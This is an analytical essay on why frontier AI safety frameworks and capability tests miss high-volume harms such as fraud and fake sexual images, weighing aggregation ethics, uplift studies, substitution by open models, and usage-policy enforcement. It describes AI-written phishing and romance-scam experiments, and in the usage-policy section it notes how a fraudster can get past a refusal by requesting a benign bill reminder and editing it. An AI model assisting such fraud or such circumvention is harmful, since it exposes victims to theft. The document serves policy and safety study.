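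In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) decides whether a harm is relevant to a death by asking whether you may use your own resources to spare yourself that harm rather than save a stranger's life. He holds that you may do so to avoid paraplegia but not a headache, so only paraplegia is relevant. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and philosophers, 64 per cent gave the same pair of answers as Voorhoeve. Only 4 per cent thought that enough cases of either condition could outweigh a life. The sample was not representative, but the result suggests that adding up all harms, however small, is unpopular even among people who have thought about such questions.

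Limited addition has a problem much like that of the merged industrial systems. Joe Horton objects that, on some versions of the view, two groups can each lose to a rival group, yet win when the two are combined and compared with their combined rivals. Hart argues in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* that this objection is not fatal. For an AI company, though, it could mean that the right priority depends on whether it considers fraud and weapons together or separately. Full addition avoids this problem, but it lets enough headaches outweigh a life.

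### Thin risks

Voorhoeve considers only choices whose results are certain, but a catastrophe might not happen. If a pandemic that would kill five million of the world's eight billion people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, each person's yearly risk of dying in it is about 1 in 16 million. That is well below the yearly risk of one in a million that HSE regards as very low. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing the pandemic risk for a year is worth about 63 cents to each person.

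If we judge by each person's chances in advance, protection from the pandemic is also a very small benefit to a very large number of people. Someone who refuses to add up small benefits would then have to dismiss the pandemic as well as the frauds. They could instead judge by what the victims would eventually suffer, in which case five million deaths easily outweigh any number of small thefts. But that approach makes it hard to justify ordinary speed limits, which also allow some deaths for the sake of convenience.

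Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues that small harms add up without limit, so enough of them can outweigh a death. One death is better than five million people each running a one in a million risk of death, since that risk would kill five people on average. But five million people running that risk is better than all of them having a moderate headache for a day, because most people would accept the risk to avoid the headache. It follows that one death is better than five million headaches. Someone who favors limits on adding up harms could reply that a small risk people would choose for themselves is different from a death imposed on someone for other people's comfort.

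### What follows for theft and abuse

For theft, the philosophical dispute has a larger effect on the number of victims counted than on the amount of money counted. On Voorhoeve's view, no number of $500 thefts could outweigh a death, because it would be wrong to keep $500 rather than save a stranger's life. Losing one's life savings is different, since most people would allow someone to keep their home and pension rather than pay for a stranger's treatment. Voorhoeve writes about health, so it is uncertain whether his test extends to money. If it does, and only losses of at least $100,000 count, about 94 per cent of the losses that older adults reported to the FTC are excluded, but about 70 per cent of the money remains. The break-even probability therefore falls by less than a third.

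For sexual abuse with fake images, the choice between the two views can change the result far more. In the earlier illustration, 200,000 victims lost 40,600 healthy years to six months of moderate depression, and a hundred suicides would raise the total to 44,600. Under full addition, the annual break-even probability would be 22 per cent for an attack that killed 5,000 people, each with 40 years left to live, and about 1 in 4,500 for a pandemic that killed five million such people.

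It is probably wrong to let a stranger die to spare oneself six months of depression. If so, only the suicides count against the deaths in the attack, and the break-even probabilities fall to 2 per cent and 1 in 50,000. The hundred suicides count fully on either view, because they are deaths too. Researchers comparing this abuse with a catastrophe therefore most need to know how many victims die or suffer lasting, disabling illness, which they cannot learn by counting images.

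## Why do capability tests not register volume?

Developers' capability tests measure the difficulty of the harmful tasks a model can do or help with, which matters a great deal for a pathogen but much less for fraud. The tests don't measure the number of incidents or the share caused by AI, and the break-even calculation depends on both.

### A test step by step

OpenAI describes its procedure in the Preparedness Framework, with biological weapons as the example:

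1. OpenAI chooses a harmful task. It divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages, from the idea to the release, and experts write questions about each, such as how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong.
2. Testers draw out the model's best performance. They use its most capable settings, the best supporting software they have and, if necessary, a version of the model that almost never refuses.
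3. They compare the score with a bar that OpenAI set in advance.
4. An internal committee reads the results. It can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, that it hasn't, or that experts should study it more closely. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, describes one of these tests. Scientists wrote up 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves and wrote three questions about each, with an error to find and correct. Twelve other scientists with doctorates then answered the questions. OpenAI set the bar at 36.4 per cent, a score that only the top fifth of those scientists would reach. When deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers so that they don't make the model look less able than it is.

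The procedure produces a set of percentages and a decision. Neither accounts for the price of an answer, the speed of the model, how many people use it or how many times they try. OpenAI does reassess a model after some changes in how it is offered, but its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding major features, not cutting the price.

Step 2 makes the test even less representative of high-volume misuse. The most capable settings are usually also the most expensive, whereas someone who wants to send a million messages will look for the cheapest settings that work. Testing the most capable settings makes sense for a pathogen, because an attacker who needs to succeed only once can afford them.

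OpenAI does consider frequency earlier, when it writes the threat model. It describes the danger behind its High threshold for biology as a greater "likelihood and frequency" of attacks. A test can leave out the number of attacks if that number reliably follows from the ability it measures, but whether it does depends on the crime.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, treats a framework as a measurement model, a way of inferring something that can't be observed directly, such as catastrophic risk, from things that can, such as test scores. The inference is valid only if the scores reflect the risk. Kasirzadeh argues that the first version of Anthropic's framework overlooked combined effects, since several models could each fall below the threshold but together exceed it. Much the same is true of one model that a great many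 people use for small crimes.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models write equally convincing fraud messages, and with either one, one recipient in a thousand pays $500. One model costs 5 cents a message and the other costs a tenth of a cent. Both models will get the same score on a test of how convincing their messages are.

A fraudster with $1,000 can buy 20,000 messages from the expensive model, which lead to 20 thefts totaling $10,000. The same money buys a million messages from the cheap model, which lead to 1,000 thefts totaling $500,000.

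In practice the difference would probably be smaller, because writing is only one of the fraudster's costs. If delivering each message also costs a cent, the totals are 6 cents and 1.1 cents, so $1,000 buys about 16,700 messages or 90,900, and the gap shrinks from fiftyfold to a little over fivefold. The fraudster may also run out of working phone numbers. Prices alone therefore can't predict volume either, but they do affect it, and the test doesn't measure them.

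A model with a lower score can even do more damage. If the cheap model convinced only one recipient in 10,000, it would score clearly lower in a test, but $1,000 would still pay for 100 thefts, five times as many as with the expensive model. With delivery costs included, however, the same budget would pay for about nine thefts with the cheap model and 17 with the expensive one.

### Whom a test compares, and with what

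Some tests measure uplift instead of a model's own score. In an uplift study, researchers typically give one group of people a model and another group a baseline of other tools, then compare how many in each group complete a task. The result depends heavily on who takes part and what the baseline is.

Large developers mostly agree on whom a model must help to reach a biology threshold. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) finds that the frameworks of the Forum's members share one core threshold, which a model reaches if it significantly helps people with limited scientific training obtain, make or use a biological threat. OpenAI calls these people "novices", by which it means anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

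The baselines differ more. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021. Anthropic used the online resources of 2023 in the version of its framework that the Frontier Model Forum examined, and Amazon used whatever other research and tools were publicly available. The Forum sees value in fixing the year, because if ordinary tools keep improving, each new model may look only slightly better than what people already have, even though a novice can now do far more than a few years ago. A fixed year shows the whole change, but the baseline may become less realistic over time.

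In biology, measuring uplift to novices also gives some indication of volume, because few people know how to make a pathogen and a model that teaches novices increases the number of possible attackers. But many people already know how to commit fraud. If 90 out of 100 experienced fraudsters can complete a scam without a model, and the same 90 can with one, the measured uplift is zero, even if the model has cut each fraudster's work from a week to an hour.

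The Forum's fuller description of the biology threshold does include help that reduces the "expertise, resources, or time" an attacker needs. An uplift study that recorded hours and money as well as success could detect when AI replaces human labour. However, the Forum applies this description to attackers with little skill, and the people who run a large fraud business are not in that group.

### A scam office before and after

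*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a business in unusual detail. It draws on interviews with 145 insiders of scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and maps one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. The division ran romance scams that led victims into fake investments of the kind described earlier. Of its staff, 87 per cent found victims and won their trust, mostly by following scripts. The other 13 per cent took the money, laundered it, managed the staff and ran the technology.

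That makes 261 chat workers. Suppose each of them handles 20 conversations a month, one conversation in 100 ends in a theft, and each theft brings in $10,000. Then suppose a model lets each worker handle ten times as many conversations. The office can dismiss most of its chat workers or keep them all:

| | Before | With the model, fewer workers | With the model, same workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat workers | 261 | 26 | 261 |
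| Conversations a month | 5,220 | 5,200 | 52,200 |
| Thefts a month | 52 | 52 | 522 |
| Money taken | $520,000 | $520,000 | $5.2 million |
| Can the office carry out the scam? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An uplift study would compare only the last row. The model caused no additional thefts in the office that dismissed its workers. In the office that kept them, it caused up to 470 more a month, assuming no other gang would have robbed the same people.

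The largest figure is probably too high. Insiders said gangs always hand the final stage to senior staff, because a mistake there wastes weeks of work. If the office's 39 other employees could complete only 150 thefts a month, the office would steal $1.5 million, and most of the extra conversations would not end in a theft.

Price decides whether the office adopts the model. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to full automation, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. Suppose a worker costs the gang $500 a month, or $25 per conversation. With the model, labour costs fall to $2.50 per conversation, so the gang saves money only if the model costs less than $22.50 per conversation. Cutting the model's price from $30 to $15 per conversation would then be enough to make the gang switch, even if the model's test scores stayed the same.

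### What the experiments measured

The best-known experiment on AI-written phishing recorded both success and cost. Phishing emails trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password, and spear phishing is the kind that attackers tailor to one person. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They then assigned each person at random to one of four kinds of email:

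| Email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, then checked by a person | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points between the experts and the AI. The experts also sent the same email to everyone in their group, while the AI tool searched the web for each person and wrote to them individually. But all three kinds of tailored email clearly did better than the spam.

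The time and money required differed far more than the click rates. When the researchers did the tool's work by hand for four people, it took them about 34 minutes per person, while the tool did it for about four cents. At those rates, one person could prepare about 14 emails by hand in an eight-hour day, and one dollar would pay for 25 automated ones. A test that reported only click rates would have shown no difference between the human experts and the tool.

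Heiding and colleagues then estimated profits, assuming that a successful fraud brings in $136 and that 2.35 per cent of clicks lead to one, a rate borrowed from ordinary online marketing. Each tailored email would earn about $1.70, whether a human or the automated tool wrote it. Using a human expert paid the average Russian wage would lose about $2 an hour, while using the tool would make about $95. Developing the tool would cost roughly $16,000, so a fraudster would need about 10,200 targets to break even. With other plausible rates, the number ranges from 2,900 to 54,000.

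The claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable comes from this model and is only as reliable as the figures the model borrows. The experiment counted clicks on a harmless link, and nobody lost money.

Romance scams require a model to keep up a deception for much longer. Gressel and colleagues asked volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two partners every day for a week. One partner was a person and the other was a program built on two language models, but the volunteers believed both were human. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished, about ten (46 per cent) installed it for the program and about four (18 per cent) for the human. Participants also reported significantly more trust in the program.

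Several features of the study may have exaggerated this result. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not professional criminals. They recommended a puzzle app, while the model recommended a productivity app, which some volunteers may have found more useful. The volunteers had also agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can ignore the first message. And they were asked only to install an app, which is a much smaller step than handing over their savings.

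The trial measured how well a model conducts a conversation. Estimating volume would require knowing how many conversations a worker can run with a model's help, and the interviews contain only hints about this. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish and translate messages and to draft replies. Fewer than 35 per cent described newer practices, such as experiments in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once.

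Later research has not necessarily come closer to measuring volume. The user study in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) showed one group three AI-written phishing emails and another group three real ones, along with harmless emails, and compared how suspicious they seemed. It didn't count clicks, because sending personalised attacks to real targets raises ethical problems. Those problems limit any experiment on fraud, and they would be worse in a study that sent attacks at a realistic scale.

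### Whether the cyber tests count attacks

OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity is the obvious counter-example, because OpenAI wrote it with the volume of attacks in mind. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as having reached the threshold. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached it but could not rule it out.

OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced ways to break in, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It uses a separate test for each skill.

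The test for finding ways to break in uses problems from security contests, where the model must exploit a flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text. OpenAI gives the model 16 attempts at each problem and scores whether it succeeds at least once in a set of 12. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten would pass about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for a model that solves it every time. The scores are fairly close, although the reliable model is ten times as productive. OpenAI acknowledges that these contests do not test the abilities that turn a single break-in into "scalable, resilient cyber operations".

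To test automation, OpenAI has the model carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated network. This is more realistic than a contest, though the network has no defenders who might notice and interrupt the attack. The test shows whether the model can complete an operation without help. That matters for volume because an attack that needs no skilled person is easier to repeat, but the test doesn't measure how many networks a criminal could attack for a given sum.

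The consistency test comes closest to measuring volume. The model tries to break into 34 web applications with known types of flaw, three times each, and OpenAI averages the results instead of taking the best. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 90 per cent of the time and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, 87 per cent. OpenAI says consistency helps to show what a given level of ability costs. Consistency is related to volume, and it has affected a threshold decision, because OpenAI had decided that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough to count as High.

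Even so, consistency only partly determines the cost of a success. If each attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability r, the average cost of a success is c / r. Raising r from 87 to 90 per cent reduces that cost by about 3 per cent, while halving the price of the model would reduce it by 50 per cent. The price can also keep falling after the model's consistency score has nearly reached its maximum.

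By September 2026, OpenAI was mainly concerned with harder attacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warns of attacks "at unprecedented speed and scale", but the tests behind Astra's Critical rating, described earlier, involved unknown flaws and well-protected systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that Astra can carry out such attacks without a person guiding each step. This autonomy could increase the number of attacks, but the Critical level differs from other levels mainly in how hard the targets are.

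Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI tests whether its models will help users commit fraud while carrying out tasks for them. It reports that Astra acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI builds such tests around difficult cases and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic, so nobody can estimate how much fraud gets through by multiplying those rates by the number of users.

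### When ability limits volume

Defenders of capability tests can reply that a model's ability limits the volume of misuse. A criminal can't automate a job that the model can't do, however cheap the model is to run, so a test that shows when a model first becomes able to do the job can give warning before high-volume misuse begins.

The cyber tests gave OpenAI advance warning. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that the contest scores of OpenAI's models rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November, and that the company announced that coming models might reach the High threshold. About three months later, OpenAI applied the High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex without waiting for a wave of attacks.

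Some results also suggest that extra attempts can't always make up for missing ability. noze's online article *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores for a test in which models work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 per cent of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7 per cent within four. If every attempt at every task had the same chance of success, four attempts would have solved about 96 per cent. Many of the tasks were evidently beyond Sol even with repeated attempts. The GPT-6 Astra model solved 88 per cent on its first attempt, more than Sol solved in four.

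Ability limits volume in this way when a job needs a skill that available models lack, and when failure has serious consequences. A hacker who fails repeatedly may alert the defenders. A failed text message usually costs a fraudster a fraction of a cent, and the fraud can make money even if 999 people in 1,000 delete the message. A mediocre model is good enough for that, so the ceiling is very low.

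Models have been good enough at writing fraudulent messages for some time. The models that matched human experts in the phishing experiment date from 2024. Testing a newer model's writing can confirm that it is still good enough, but can no longer provide warning of further growth in misuse, which depends on price, access and how many criminals choose to use the models.

A test could still give useful warning about the last stage of a romance scam, which gangs leave only to senior staff. In the office described above, a model that could overcome a victim's doubts and secure the payment would remove the limit of 150 thefts a month. Developers could test for that ability and publish the cost and minutes of human work per success, as Heiding and colleagues did for phishing. Those figures would show when a model becomes cheaper than a worker. Estimating total thefts would also require knowing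 how many gangs use the model and how many people they contact, which no laboratory test can measure.

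## Does a frontier model add harm if weaker models would do?

Models have been able to write convincing scam messages since at least 2024. Developers can use this fact to defend the narrow scope of their frameworks:

1. Fraud and fake sexual images need only an ordinary model.
2. Anyone can get an ordinary model, often for nothing.
3. A criminal whom a frontier model refuses will therefore use another model and do just as much harm.
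4. Restricting the frontier model prevents nothing, so its thresholds should ignore these harms.

Steps 1 and 2 are largely true. Step 3 is a claim about how criminals behave, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

### What the developers' documents support

The argument relies on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and other models already allow. The Frontier Model Forum lists "heightened marginal risk" first among four features of risks that suit a frontier safety framework. To meet this condition, a model must offer more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools", such as search engines. The Forum doesn't discuss fraud or fake images, but the condition would exclude them if older tools work equally well.

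When developers count only the harm a model adds beyond existing tools, how much they exclude depends on which tools they count as existing. In the Forum's 2025 survey of its members, Microsoft counted current open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Meta also counted other companies' frontier models. Under Meta's rule, a model that only equals a rival's counts as adding no harm, however much damage criminals do with both.

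The marginal risk section of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives this argument limited support. It covers only the dangers OpenAI already tracks, and concerns how strong the safeguards must be. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker protections. It must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. Applying the same standard to fraud would require evidence that criminals do switch to weaker models and lose nothing by it.

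### How to assess marginal risk

The fullest method comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They designed it for open-weight models, but it also works for a hosted model, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
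2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without the model.
3. Establish what already protects people from it, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds harm which the existing protections won't stop.
5. Consider how easily new protections could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that six were incomplete. They then tried the method on two threats and got opposite results.

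For software that searches automatically for security flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the new models as well, and no attacker was known to have succeeded with an open model. But in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used an open model called GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Although this was not the work of criminals, it would be hard to call the marginal risk low today.

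Kapoor and colleagues found that open models pose a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images. People had long made such pictures with Photoshop, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 with earlier techniques. Open models let people train a version on one specific woman, which someone with no skill could then use. Many of these models run on an ordinary laptop or phone, and users can easily remove their safeguards.

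Once open models have made fake images easy to produce, the next hosted model that can make them appears to add very little risk. A model's marginal risk therefore depends on when it is released. If five equally good image generators are released one after another, the first counts as adding all the risk and the other four as adding none, even if each produces a fifth of the images.

### How far behind the substitutes are

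In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general ability, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated the lag at around three months.

The lag may be longer than this. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. If that also applies to Epoch's index, the average lag is closer to eight months. The difference matters little for scam messages. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models that year, scores 129 on the index. OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025 that scores 141, and the Chinese company Moonshot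 released one in April 2026 that scores 152. The index doesn't measure how well a model deceives people, but a fraudster who was content with GPT-4o now has several free replacements.

For more demanding crimes, the lag of open models behind closed ones gives defenders some time. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that open models trailed by four to seven months in their ability to carry out cyberattacks, down from a previous gap of six to ten months. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2, a leading open model, significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

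Such a delay can be worthwhile. Suppose a new ability, such as holding a natural telephone conversation in any language, would add $300 million a year to fraud losses. If open models gain it four months after frontier models do, withholding it from criminals during that time would prevent up to $100 million in losses. After that, withholding it helps only to the extent that criminals don't switch to open models.

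### Do blocked offenders switch?

The scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT every day, although they could have used something else. Their choice shows that they found it better or more convenient, but not by how much. If a gang can steal $100 with one model for every $99 with another, it will always choose the first, but blocking that model would reduce the amount stolen by only 1 per cent. The difference is probably small for these scams, because many models can polish and translate messages.

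Other criminals have built on open models, and the clearest case is the image generators trained on particular women. Kapoor and colleagues also mention tools advertised on the dark web for finding software flaws, though it was unclear whether these used open models.

Criminologists have studied the general problem, which they call displacement, for decades. When the police or a shop blocks one opportunity for crime, offenders may move to another place, time, target or method. They may also give up. Crime sometimes falls even where nobody took precautions, an effect called diffusion of benefits.

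The main review, Guerette and Bowers's *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), covered 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects that had looked for displacement or diffusion, often in several ways. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports that displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the 572 examinations and diffusion in 27 per cent. In the 13 studies where researchers could compare the amounts, less crime moved elsewhere, on average, than was prevented.

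Criminologists would call a switch from one AI model to another tactical displacement, meaning a change of method. Researchers looked for this in only 49 of the 572 examinations and found it in 22 per cent of those. In almost half of the 572, they looked for crime moving to a nearby place. One of the closest parallels to AI-assisted fraud comes from Sweden, where new identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud and researchers found no sign that the offenders had moved to other crimes.

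The 26 per cent figure is the share of examinations that found any displacement, not the share of criminals who switched. In each of those examinations, the number of offenders who moved could have been large or small. There are good reasons to expect more displacement in fraud than in the crimes these projects usually dealt with. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely to look for another way, especially if it is close at hand and needs no new skills. Another chatbot is a few clicks away and works in much the same way. The Center also warns that some displacement goes unnoticed because offenders move to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud.

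People who make fake sexual images for amusement have less reason to persist. The number of Grok images rose and fell suddenly, as described earlier, even though "nudify" apps were already available. This suggests that opportunity mattered a great deal. The substitute argument is therefore probably weakest for fake images, even though the substitutes work very well.

### How much a restriction prevents

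Suppose a developer blocks a group of criminals from its model. A fraction d of them switch to a substitute, with which each does e times as much harm as before, and the rest stop. The harm that remains is d × e of the original, so the share prevented is:

1 − d × e

A restriction "prevents nothing" only if d × e is at least 1. For that to happen, either everyone must switch to a weaker model and do just as much harm with it, or those who switch must do enough extra harm to make up for those who stop. The invented figures below show how much the answer can vary.

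| Who is blocked | d | e | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs that all switch and lose nothing | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Gangs that mostly switch to a slightly worse model | 0.9 | 0.95 | 14.5% |
| Gangs that mostly switch to a cheaper model and send more messages | 0.9 | 1.2 | −8% |
| Gangs that have to go back to writing by hand | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Casual makers of fake images | 0.2 | 0.8 | 84% |

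The negative figure means that harm increases. This could happen because open models are often much cheaper to run and their safeguards are easy to bypass, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports. Also, when a gang switches to a model on its own computer, the company that could have monitored it no longer can.

Human workers count as substitutes too. In the scam office described in the previous section, a model let each worker handle ten times as many conversations. If the office kept all its workers, losing every model would cut its conversations by nine-tenths, so e would be about 0.1. If it had instead used the model only to dismiss workers, it could hire them back and rob just as many people, so e would be 1. The restriction would then raise the office's wage bill without protecting anyone.

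Switching also takes time, so even if every gang eventually finds a perfect substitute, a month of disruption would prevent about 8 per cent of a year's harm. But the formula leaves out criminals who were never blocked, and they may rob the victims the blocked gangs no longer reach.

Nobody has good measurements of d or e for AI misuse, though tracking the income of fraud rings that lose access, as suggested earlier, would help. Until we have them, we can't assume that a frontier model adds no harm, and it probably adds some in the case of casual offenders.

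### When every developer makes the same argument

Suppose criminals use five interchangeable models to steal $100 million a year, $20 million with each. If one developer blocks them, they move to the other four models and still steal $100 million. Each developer can truthfully report that its own model adds nothing to the total. But blocking the criminals from all five models would prevent the full $100 million in theft if there were no other substitute.

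The Frontier Model Forum calls a version of this problem "risk creep". Several models may each add too little risk to cross a threshold, while the additions compound into a large increase. For example, if each of ten successive models raises the risk by 5 per cent over the one before, the total rises by 63 per cent. A developer that compares its model only with the latest rival will see a 5 per cent increase each time. A fixed baseline like OpenAI's avoids this, but the Forum warns that it could hold back a careful company while less careful ones carry on.

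In a well-known example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, each of the "Harmless Torturers" presses a button that slightly increases every victim's pain. Nobody can feel the difference one press makes, but together the torturers cause agony. *What We Together Do*, a rough draft by Parfit (1988), adds a milder case that suits AI companies better, because nobody in it wants to hurt anyone. Many drivers in a city fail to repair their exhaust purifiers, and the polluted air makes people suffer.

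In his 1984 book, Parfit considered saying that each torturer acts wrongly because he belongs to a group that together does great harm. He dropped that explanation as unnecessary in the 1988 draft, where he instead adds up the tiny effects of each person's own act on everyone. With a thousand torturers and a thousand victims, each torturer causes a thousandth of each victim's pain, which adds up to as much suffering as if he had tortured one person by himself.

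On this view, a developer is right to ask how much harm its own model adds, but it shouldn't dismiss that harm just because it is small for each person. If a model costs 300 million people an average of one extra cent each per year, it adds $3 million of harm a year.

Parfit's argument doesn't show that a contribution is wrong if it makes no difference at all. In another of his examples, wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and many helpers can each pour a pint of water into a cart that will go out to them. While the cart has room, each pint gives every man a little more water. Once it is full, any extra pint spills. Restricting a model is like adding a pint to a cart with room in it if d × e is below 1, and to a full cart if d × e equals 1. For the five developers above, d × e equals 1 as long as each acts alone.

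Unilateral restraint can then do more harm than good, because it has costs, including the loss to honest users. *The Difference We Make* (Forcehimes and Semrau, 2015) describes the same difficulty with carbon emissions, where the efforts of someone who acts alone are "merely costs". Parfit accepts that a pointless cost makes the outcome slightly worse, but he thinks we should judge an act by its expected results, which depend partly on the chance that others will join in. If restraint costs a developer and its customers $2 million, and restraint by all five developers would save $100 million, acting first is worthwhile if it has more than a 2 per cent chance of bringing the others along. That counts only the first developer's costs. If restraint costs $2 million for each of the five, the chance has to be more than about 2.2 per cent.

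The philosopher Jonathan Glover discusses a scientist who takes a job in a chemical weapons laboratory because somebody else would take it otherwise. Pomona College (2021) explains two replies to such excuses in notes for an ethics course. First, an act that seems to change nothing may start or stop a spiral, as when people vote for a losing party so that its support doesn't collapse. Second, it can be unfair to leave one's share of a task to others, even if the result is the same. An AI company's refusal to help fraudsters might change little at first but make it harder for the next company to help them.

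Some developers already make their safeguards partly conditional on what others do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Google has warned that some of its measures lose much of their social value if the industry doesn't apply them broadly. A joint rule against fraud would fit this reasoning better than separate promises. Suppose that when one company blocks fraud gangs, 90 per cent of them switch to a model that is 95 per cent as effective. Suppose also that when every company with a hosted model blocks them, only 40 per cent manage to set up an open model, which is also 95 per cent as effective. The harm prevented would rise from 14.5 per cent when one company acts alone to 62 per cent when they all do.

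Open models would still limit what an agreement could achieve. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of certain frontier models does not yet cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Kapoor and colleagues think it is generally not feasible to stop the spread of image models that run on a laptop, but that it is feasible to act against people who distribute versions made specifically for sexual abuse.

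## Do usage policies and trust-and-safety teams fill the gap?

Usage policies and trust-and-safety teams fill part of the gap. AI companies forbid fraud and fake sexual images in their usage policies, and their trust-and-safety teams look for violators and close their accounts. These teams deal with many of the harms that frontier safety frameworks leave out. But unlike a framework, a usage policy binds the customer rather than the company. In the documents describing this work, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says how much fraud would make it withdraw a model or hold back the next one.

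### How the companies divide the work

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the company's Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. Anthropic says it wants to keep the scaling policy focused on its most central measures instead of expanding it to meet every obligation. A separate Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) covers the requirements of laws such as California's SB 53. It deals with cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so it has no category for ordinary fraud either.

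OpenAI divides the work in much the same way, leaving persuasion and harms below the Preparedness Framework's threshold to its wider safety work.

### One account, from rule to report

A fraudster who uses ChatGPT to write fake bank messages violates OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which forbid "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". The model is also trained to refuse harmful requests, so it may refuse a plain request for such a message. But he can ask for a polite reminder about an unpaid bill and change the details himself.

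OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists automated checks that include reasoning models, blocklists, hash-matching and classifiers, which sort content into acceptable and suspicious. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, so it can't catch a newly written message. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* mentions tools that also examine users' behaviour, which are more likely to catch the fraudster. Human investigators also search for activity that could be used to defraud people, according to OpenAI's 2024 report under the EU's Digital Services Act.

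Staff may review a flagged account. OpenAI can then send a warning, which leaves the account open. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* gives phishing and automated spam as examples of violations and says that repeated violations may lead to restrictions or permanent closure. Anthropic (2026) describes similar steps, from altering a request to banning the user. The company also investigates activity across several accounts, which matters for fraud because a gang can split its work so that no single account looks unusual.

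As a last step, both companies report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, and OpenAI refers some threats of violence to the police. Neither kind of report covers a fraudster who uses a model to polish his messages, so losing his account may be the only consequence.

A Canadian case shows that serious harm can follow a successful detection. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, a human reviewed it, and OpenAI closed it for breaking the usage policy. OpenAI didn't tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent plan for violence. Eight months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), police alleged that the account's owner had killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge before killing herself.

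O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told the Canadian government in a letter that the company found a second account only after the police released her name. Its system for detecting repeat offenders had missed it. OpenAI has made its criteria for referral more flexible, because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and says it would report the first account if it found it today. Nobody knows whether a report would have prevented the shooting. In a table of closed accounts, the first account would still count as one violation found and dealt with.

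### Anthropic's method for judging harm

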